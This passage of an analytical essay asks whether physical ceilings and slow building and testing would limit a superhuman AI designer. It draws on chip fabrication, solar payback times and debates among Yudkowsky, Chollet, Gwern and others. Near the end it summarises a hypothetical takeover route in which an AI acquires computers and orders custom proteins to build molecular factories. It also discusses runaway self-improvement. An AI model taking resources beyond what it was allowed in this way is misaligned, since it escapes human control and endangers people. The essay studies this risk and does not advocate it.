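| More progress per unit of effort | Larger gains per attempt, starting from the same performance | More attempts that nobody counted |
| Plateau closer to the ceiling | The same method beats a record that had stood despite steady human effort | A record that had stood because people stopped trying |
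| Earlier start on the next method | A new method takes the lead while the old one is still improving | A method that was about to arrive anyway |

Without a count of the designs people tried over those months, we can't tell whether the cache result came from more attempts, better ones or both. The distinction matters most where attempts are expensive, because a designer can run a million simulations but probably can't make a million test wafers.

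### A tenfold speed-up near the ceiling

Suppose today's engineers would take 24 years to raise a technology from 90 to 99 percent of its ceiling. On a logistic curve, they would take another 23 years to get from 99 to 99.9 percent. A designer ten times as fast would need 2.4 years for the first step and 2.3 for the second, but the second would still add only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 9 for the first.

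At 99 percent, the fast designer gains about one point a year, roughly what the human team gained at 90 percent. The remaining gap is a tenth as large, which offsets the designer's tenfold advantage. This is true whether the designer makes ten times as many attempts or gets ten times as much from each.

Progress slows more sharply under random search than on the logistic curve. In the earlier example of random engine designs, the second climb takes ten times as many trials as the first, so the human team would need 240 years for it and the fast designer 24.

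### The bottleneck formula

The analysis so far assumes that the designer speeds up every part of a project, but building and testing may take as long as before. If a project has 60 days of design and 40 of building and testing, a designer ten times as fast finishes the design in 6 days. The project then takes 46 days instead of 100, which is about 2.2 times as fast.

In general, if a share f of the project's time cannot be hurried and the rest goes s times as fast:

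speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run on several processors at once. As s grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. If f is 40 percent, the speed-up can't exceed 2.5, even if design takes no time.

| Share that cannot be hurried (f) | Design 10 times as fast | Design 100 times as fast | Unlimited design speed |
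|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 percent | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once design is fast, speeding it up further saves little time. Going from 10 to 100 times as fast shortens the 46-day project to about 41 days. Halving the building and testing time instead shortens it to 26 days.

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of f, and it assumes that the stages happen one after another. Where they overlap, we have to measure f along the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

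### How long a new process node takes

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a chipmaking node such as A14, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up.

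Construction and ramp-up therefore take three to five of the five to seven years. That puts f at 60 percent (three of five years) to 71 percent (five of seven). A designer that developed the process instantly would speed up the whole project by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.7. The true value of f is probably higher, because development also involves making and testing wafers.

A14 shows how much is left to do after a process mostly works. In July 2026, TSMC reported that close to 90 percent of its A14 test memory chips were good, but it still planned only early "risk" production for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

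Wei has a motive to stress these delays. He made the April remark amid questions about Elon Musk's Terafab, a would-be competitor, and an established chipmaker benefits if newcomers believe there are no shortcuts. But TSMC also has a strong reason to hurry, because customers want more advanced chips than it can make. It raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and Wei still said there were "no shortcuts."

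TSMC releases full nodes more often than every five years because it works on several at once. N2 and A14, for example, are about three years apart. A faster designer could add more projects to this pipeline, but the next node would often be too far along to benefit from lessons from mass-producing the last one.

Reducing the need for new construction is more promising. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Its A13 node, a shrunken version of A14, is due only a year after A14, though the gain in density is small. A superhuman designer could look for processes that run on existing machines, but it would have fewer designs to choose from.

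### Fewer and better tests

Better simulation lowers f by replacing physical tests with computation. In the 100-day project, suppose tests take 30 of the 40 fixed days and simulation replaces two-thirds of that testing. The fixed part falls to 20 days, and the limit on the speed-up doubles from 2.5 to 5.

Simulation works best where scientists know the physics and computers can solve the equations accurately, as with airflow over a wing. It helps much less when the result depends on slow wear or on an effect nobody has measured. A strong optimizer also exploits errors in a simulation, like the loophole in the cache simulator, so someone still has to check its best designs in the real world.

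Choosing experiments well is the other way to lower f, but fewer experiments don't always take less time. On the dial with 1,000 settings, a designer who learned from each result needed only about 15 tests. If each test takes three months, those 15 tests take almost four years.

The same designer could test every 32nd setting at once, which takes 31 tests, and then test all the untested settings near the best one, which takes at most 62 more. This uses six times as many tests but finishes in six months. Testing all 1,000 settings together would take three months. Because f depends on the number of rounds, a designer with plenty of laboratory space should often run more experiments than it needs. A simulation that could narrow the range to 60 settings beforehand would remove a round without adding tests.

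Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, predicts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that once AI has taken over AI research, the resulting systems will need orders of magnitude less data to learn new skills, including semiconductor manufacturing. Nobody has measured such an ability in a factory.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that intelligence can replace experience so easily. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a generally capable system could work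 out the rest by trial and error.

Lee's example is about recovering old know-how rather than inventing new technology. But a new node needs the same kind of know-how during its ramp-up, and AI can't train on experience that nobody has yet. Cotra's second reply therefore matters more here, and it depends on how many rounds of trial and error the system would need.

### How soon radically new technologies could arrive

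Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to need no more than a year or two to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) divide this claim into two parts. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that a shortage of very good researchers is the main obstacle to such technologies. They object that almost nobody has estimated how hard any specific technology is to build.

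By the bottleneck formula, a project that would take people T years still takes f × T years with unlimited design speed, where f is the fraction of the time spent on steps that nobody can speed up. A technology 50 human years away could arrive within two years only if those steps take at most two years, or 4 percent of the total. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI researchers to deliver a "century in a decade" of technological progress, which by the same reasoning requires f to average below 10 percent.

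Even a new process node in a new factory would miss the two-year deadline unless construction and ramp-up also got faster. A supporter of Cotra's view could answer that AI would speed those up too, or would choose technologies that need little construction. In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggests that AI in a data centre could direct laboratory work toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find something, but thinks a new approach like this could take decades to develop.

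Cotra gave the general case for doubt in a podcast interview with Wiblin, recorded in October 2025. People who expect slower change think that any story of easy, rapid progress overlooks bottlenecks. People who expect faster change reply that if AI and robots did all the work of making more AI and robots, only physical constraints would limit growth. Neither argument gives a value of f for nanotechnology or anything else.

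In Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho propose defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimating the time or resources needed. This can be useful even if the AI isn't superhuman. If a billion systems as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the estimate would show which step limited them.

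Denain and Ho also answer the objection that such studies never work. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. They admit that they picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's result also falls short of a forecast, because it showed that spaceflight was possible but not how long it would take. We can't infer f from the 41 years either, since few people worked on rockets for much of that time.

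### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Denain and Ho know of only one public study of the kind they want, *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In it, Binder asks how fast a solar power system could reproduce itself if robot labour were abundant.

The calculation starts from the energy payback time, the number of days a system needs to generate the energy used to make it. Binder's design for a system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines has a payback time of 10.4 days, so it can grow by at most 1/10.4, or 9.6 percent, a day. At that rate it doubles in 7.2 days. The table shows how the estimate changes as it includes more of the surrounding economy.

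| What the calculation includes | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| Also the energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| Also the time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

The final figure ranges from 9 to 23 days across four versions of the system, with and without batteries and long power lines. It stays between about ten days and a month even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

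Today's large silicon solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, about 35 times as long as Binder's design. Most of the difference comes from using a film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year instead of 25 years. Better efficiency explains little of it. Binder assumes panels that turn 25 percent of sunlight into electricity, and the limit for an ideal cell with two absorbers is about 46 percent, so even a perfect cell of that kind would produce less than twice as much. A designer free to give up durability could gain far more than one that kept improving efficiency.

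Short lives also make testing quicker, since nobody has to show that the panels will survive for decades, but some testing is still needed. Binder's batteries rely on a catalyst that must last a year, or 8,760 hours, and researchers have only demonstrated it for hundreds of hours. With a simpler catalyst, the batteries would return about 50 percent of the energy stored in them, down from about 55 percent.

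The physical ceiling matters here too, though less than the delays do in the fastest cases. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and this ratio has barely changed in decades. If every material reached its minimum, the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system would fall by two-thirds, to 3.4 days. But processing materials would still take time, so the maximum growth rate, excluding the factories, would rise only 2.3-fold. As in the bottleneck formula, the part that cannot be sped up becomes a larger share of the total as everything else improves.

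Binder's figures are upper bounds on the growth of a finished design. They suggest that a suitable design, once it existed, might not take long to build on a large scale. But they allow for decades of engineering advances beforehand, so they don't support the claim that new technologies would arrive within a year or two.

Estimates for existing technology suggest slower growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, tentatively estimate a similar doubling time for the number of robots, which last took six years to double. If robots could build chip factories faster by the same proportion, construction would take a few months instead of two to three years. However, Binder finds robots, vehicles and silicon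 chips harder to estimate than energy because their supply chains are longer, and thinks they could limit growth more than solar power does.

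## The argument that physical ceilings limit a superhuman designer

Building and testing limit how fast a superhuman designer could work. Physical ceilings may also limit how much its work would be worth. A sceptic could put the case like this:

1. Many important technologies are already near their physical ceilings.
2. Those ceilings are the reason they now improve slowly.
3. The ceilings bind every designer, however intelligent.
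4. The gains that remain are too small to give anyone a decisive advantage over rivals.

If all of this is true, design skill beyond the human level would bring little power in those mature technologies. The broader conclusion that superhuman AI wouldn't be very powerful or dangerous follows only if nearly every technology that could give someone power is near its ceiling.

### How much technology is near a ceiling

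The best white LEDs and wind rotors are already within a factor of two of their ceilings. But lamps, rotors and radio links are a poor sample of technology as a whole, because people who write about ceilings tend to pick mature technologies whose ceilings physicists can calculate. Chips matter at least as much, and they could become a hundred times as energy-efficient, or far more.

Software may have even more room to improve. Forethought estimated how much more efficiently AI could learn, starting from a figure of about 10²⁴ operations for everything a person learns in a lifetime. In 2025 it projected that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, or 100,000 times as many. Forethought thinks AI could gain another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because the brain isn't an ideal learner and people spend little of their time studying. Together, these factors give a possible improvement of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵,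 with a midpoint on a log scale of a trillion-fold.

This estimate is much less certain than the Betz limit. The lifetime figure leaves out the head start that evolution gave the brain, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Even if the estimate is a million times too high, software could still improve a million-fold.

Manual work also has room to improve. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect that AI could direct manual workers well enough to make them about as productive as today's best workers, or more so. They think productivity would level off after a moderate gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

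We don't know what share of useful technology is near a ceiling, but a calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose people keep buying the same things, and the prices of products near their ceilings can fall by at most a factor of 1.3.

| Share of spending on products near a ceiling | Overall fall in cost if everything else becomes ten times as cheap | Overall fall if everything else becomes free |
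|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.0-fold | 13-fold |
| 40 percent | 2.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 70 percent | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |

If mature products took 70 percent of spending, they would limit the overall gain to less than twofold. This is Amdahl's law applied to money instead of time. It is the best case for the sceptic, because people would shift their spending toward whatever became cheap, making the real gain larger.

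The calculation also averages over the whole economy, while power may depend on a few products, such as weapons, that make up a small part of it. Denain and Ho of Epoch AI similarly argue that even if we knew AI would raise world output a hundredfold, we still wouldn't know whether it could develop the means to take over the world.

### Slow progress without a ceiling

When a technology is close to a calculated ceiling, as wind rotors are, little room for improvement remains, whatever slowed progress. The cause of a slowdown matters more for crops and medicines, because there is no simple physical formula for their ceilings and a sceptic has to infer one from the slowdown. But fishing out, in which the easiest ideas are found first, can cause the same slowdown far from any ceiling.

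Human researchers may also be bad at working together. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judged that science and technology had changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He suspects that much of the extra effort is wasted. Besides the burden of knowledge, he points to the slowness of speech and writing, and to bureaucracies that send people to work on the wrong problems. AI could avoid some of this by copying a trained system instead of teaching a new one.

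Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the example a good deal.

Poor organisation is a harder explanation to apply to the chip industry. Yudkowsky concedes that Intel plans its research centrally and may add researchers at about the pace its problems require. Chip firms also have strong commercial reasons to organise research well, yet they needed 18 times as much research effort to maintain the same rate of progress. Poor organisation may well explain some slowdowns, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much.

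### Ways around a ceiling

*Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an essay on Substack, states the third premise in its strongest form: "none of the limits is surpassable by adding intelligence." This is true of a correctly stated limit, but a limit applies to one metric under certain conditions, and customers usually care about something broader.

A gas boiler heating a house can't turn more than 100 percent of its fuel's energy into heat, and a good one already manages more than 90 percent. A heat pump instead uses electricity to move heat from the cold air outside into the house, and it typically delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. If the electricity comes from a gas plant that is 60 percent efficient, which is near the ceiling for such plants, each unit of fuel energy puts 1.8 units of heat into the house, about twice as much as the boiler. The heat pump exceeds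 the boiler's ceiling without breaking any law of nature because most of the heat it delivers comes from the outside air.

Yudkowsky uses the compressor air conditioner, a heat pump working in reverse, as an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone in 1517 who saw the design wouldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Likewise, an engineer could have been right about the best possible fireplace and still have badly underestimated how well people would one day heat their homes.

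A designer can get around a ceiling by changing the system, as with the heat pump, by changing an assumption, as with tandem solar cells, or by changing the metric, as with Binder's short-lived solar panels, where the metric changed from efficiency to energy payback time.

The essayist Gwern makes a similar case about the limits of computation in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The target is an argument by Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology writer, that many important problems get harder so steeply with size that more intelligence soon stops helping. Gwern breaks this argument into steps much like the four premises above:

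- most tasks that matter belong to classes of problem that get harder very steeply with size;
- even the best AI could therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can;
- it would earn only slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

Gwern replies that the results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a hard problem, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Nobody needs the exact answer, so the theoretical difficulty hardly matters.

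The same example also supports the sceptic. No designer, however intelligent, can shorten that route by more than 0.0474 percent. To gain more, a designer would have to change the problem, perhaps by moving the warehouses or combining deliveries. Gwern describes a change of this kind, in which a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that a robot that sees less well than a person can still find its way around.

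So the third premise holds for a given metric and method, but it weakens as the designer becomes free to change more. Some customers can't switch to a different metric, though. The owner of a gas plant who must sell electricity from gas gains nothing from a better way to heat houses. Every new system also has its own ceiling. With 0 °C air outside and 35 °C water in the radiators, a perfect heat pump would deliver 8.8 units of heat per unit of electricity, about three times what ordinary ones deliver. And the designer first has to find the new system, which may take physical tests that nobody can speed up.

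Yudkowsky adds that a superhuman designer might exploit undiscovered laws of physics. He grants that new physics can also bring new limits, as it did with the speed of light, which nineteenth-century engineers didn't know was a limit. He also worries that nobody could ever refute an appeal to unknown physics, and says his case is meant to work without one. The argument is better without that appeal, since nothing suggests that the Carnot or Betz limits are wrong.

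### A ceiling on intelligence itself

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, proposes a limit on the designer rather than on its products. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* page gives the underlying definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it hasn't seen before, and an efficiency has a maximum. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical.

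Chollet accepts that smart people aren't quite at the bound, and that machines will also be faster and have better memory. But Chollet thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

The earlier example of a dial with 1,000 settings shows what such a bound could look like. No strategy can guarantee finding the best setting in fewer than 15 tests, so a genius would have no advantage over an ordinary engineer who knows the right strategy. However, a designer who understood why the dial behaves as it does might narrow the range to 60 settings before testing and then need only nine tests. The bound depends on what the designer already knows, and a superhuman designer would probably know more than a human one.

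Yudkowsky's 2013 paper argues the opposite, that there is "great visible headroom" above human intelligence. People play chess and write programs with brains that evolved for other tasks, such as spotting predators and making tools. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations per second, less than a millionth as many. He also sees no reason why designing a better mind should suddenly become very hard just above the human level.

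Chollet and Yudkowsky are partly measuring different things. Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet cites AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself in three days to play Go better than any person. But in those three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. By Chollet's definition it learned less efficiently than human champions do, though it would have beaten any of them. If power depends on results, a limit on learning efficiency doesn't stop a machine from surpassing people by practising far more.

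The limit matters more for products such as jet engines, where practice is expensive. If human engineers already learn nearly as much as possible from each engine test, a superhuman designer would gain less there than its record in games suggests. Chollet may well be right about some kinds of engineering, but we can't determine which ones from a metaphor about a ball.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence isn't a single number like height but calls the rest of the claim mostly wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, give a more specific reason for a limit. They argue that some outcomes, such as elections, are partly random, and that trained people already predict them about as well as anyone can. Their argument applies less to engineering, because a designer who can't predict how a part will behave can often build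 it and test it.

A limit on intelligence also doesn't limit speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates how fast a machine could think. A transistor switches billions of times a second, and a neuron fires at most about 100 times. Even if a machine needed 1,000 switching steps in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The calculation shows what hardware allows, not how fast any real system would think. A designer that fast would also spend most of its time waiting for tests.

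### What small gains add up to

The fourth premise is that the remaining gains are too small to matter. But small gains can compound. If a product's performance depends on twenty factors that multiply together, and a designer improves each by 3 percent, performance rises by:

1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8 times

Each improvement is small, but together they nearly double performance. Gwern makes the same point about scientists, whose success may depend on intelligence times motivation times creativity, so being slightly better at each makes a large difference.

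The figure of 1.8 holds only if the gains are independent, and gains in one product usually interact. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a blog post by an engineer, gives the example of a heavier car, which is safer but burns more fuel. The table shows how quickly such trade-offs reduce the total.

| How the twenty gains combine | Overall improvement |
|---|---|
| Twenty factors multiply, and none affects the others | 1.81-fold |
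| Each gain also makes overall performance 1 percent worse | 1.48-fold |
| Each gain also makes overall performance 2 percent worse | 1.21-fold |
| Twenty parts each get 3 percent lighter, and their weights add up | 1.03-fold |

Making every part of an aircraft 3 percent lighter makes the whole aircraft only 3 percent lighter, however many parts it has. Gains multiply only along a chain, such as fuel to electricity to light, where each step uses the output of the one before, and few products have a chain of twenty steps.

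Small gains can't compound past a physical ceiling. Twenty successive gains of 3 percent would raise a gas plant's efficiency from 64 percent to 116 percent, which is impossible. The reply that small gains compound therefore works only if the product has many separate factors and each has room to improve.

Another reply to the premise is that a narrow margin can decide a contest. Gwern mentions horse races, where a fraction of a second decides who wins, and shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of revenue. If a company spends $97 to earn $100, cutting its costs by 1.5 percent raises its profit from $3 to about $4.50.

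Gwern uses chess to illustrate repeated contests. A 2016 program's rating implied a score of about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The calculation treats every game as a win or a loss, although many would end in draws, and the program's advantage in a single game was already large.

With a narrower edge, the outcome depends heavily on the number of rounds. A player who wins 55 percent of games would win a five-game match only 59 percent of the time, a 101-game match 84 percent of the time, and a 1,001-game match 99.9 percent of the time. A small edge therefore matters a great deal in something like stock trading, which has thousands of rounds, and much less in a conflict that a few battles decide.

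In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in technology and planning to dominate others, citing the Spanish conquistadors as an example. This is weak support for the idea that the last few percent of a mature technology can be decisive, because the Spanish advantage was much larger than the difference between a good turbine and a perfect one. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, which their opponents lacked, and smallpox and large numbers of local allies also helped them.

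Rivals can also copy a better design. If they need L years to copy it, and the leader improves by a fraction g each year, the leader stays ahead by a factor of:

(1 + g)^L

If rivals take three years to copy each advance, a leader who improves by 1 percent a year is only 3 percent ahead. At 35 percent a year, the rate at which chips improved for decades, the same delay gives a 2.5-fold lead. Copying therefore nearly erases a lead in a technology close to its ceiling, which supports the sceptic, but a lead can be large where progress is still fast.

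Some products are very hard to copy. Smith's example is the mirrors that the German firm Zeiss makes for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. The know-how is spread across so many employees that nobody could write it all down or sell it to a competitor. Smith expects AI to pick up this kind of knowledge from sensors and recordings of people at work, which would help lagging firms catch up. AI might therefore shorten the lead it gives a designer, unless one group keeps the best AI to itself.

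### From mature products to AI risk

The argument holds up fairly well for products judged by a metric with a known ceiling. For example, no designer will make a wind rotor that captures twice as much energy per square metre as today's best. But it doesn't follow that superhuman AI wouldn't be powerful.

In the 2017 reply, Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless." A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Gwern similarly argues that AI improvements will end somewhere, and that what matters is how far above human ability they end.

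The AI's route to power in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also doesn't depend on mature products. The AI first improves its own code and acquires more computers. It then learns to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to the code will reach a ceiling, but expects the AI to get this far before reaching it.

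Whether it would get that far depends on how much each improvement helps the AI find the next one. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases k new neutrons on average. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of:

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

At a k of 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain and then dies out. At 1 or above, it keeps going until it reaches a ceiling. Yudkowsky calls the first outcome an intelligence fizzle and fairly describes the argument for it, which is that the easy ideas run out, each gain takes exponentially more work, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one. He thinks k will be well above 1, partly because evolution didn't seem to need more and more time for each improvement to our ancestors' brains.

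*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates from current data that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If we take this to mean that each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, with k between 0.1 and 0.2, self-improvement adds only 11 to 25 percent to each initial gain. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this estimate could be wrong in the same way. Even if it is right about today's systems, k could rise as AI takes over more of the research.

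Both sides have used protein folding as an example, but it hasn't settled the matter. In the argument that Gwern criticises, Naam cited it as a problem that can be exponentially hard. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements, without solving the physics exactly, which counts against Naam's argument from hardness. But no molecular factories followed, so predicting protein shapes was evidently not the main obstacle on Yudkowsky's route. This is a weak test of what a general AI could do, because AlphaFold 2 can't plan or order anything.

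Smith notes that AI recently disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old maths problem, while employment and everyday life have barely changed. This is some evidence that great skill at thinking doesn't quickly turn into power, though the period is short. Smith also points out that AI could transform the economy without being smarter than people, because we can make more of it by building data centres. A physical ceiling on a product doesn't limit the number of copies of the AI.

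The case for AI risk also depends on claims that have nothing to do with technology's limits. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarises the usual argument before criticising it. The argument's first step is that superhuman systems would probably pursue goals of their own accord, and a sceptic would need grounds other than physical ceilings to reject it.
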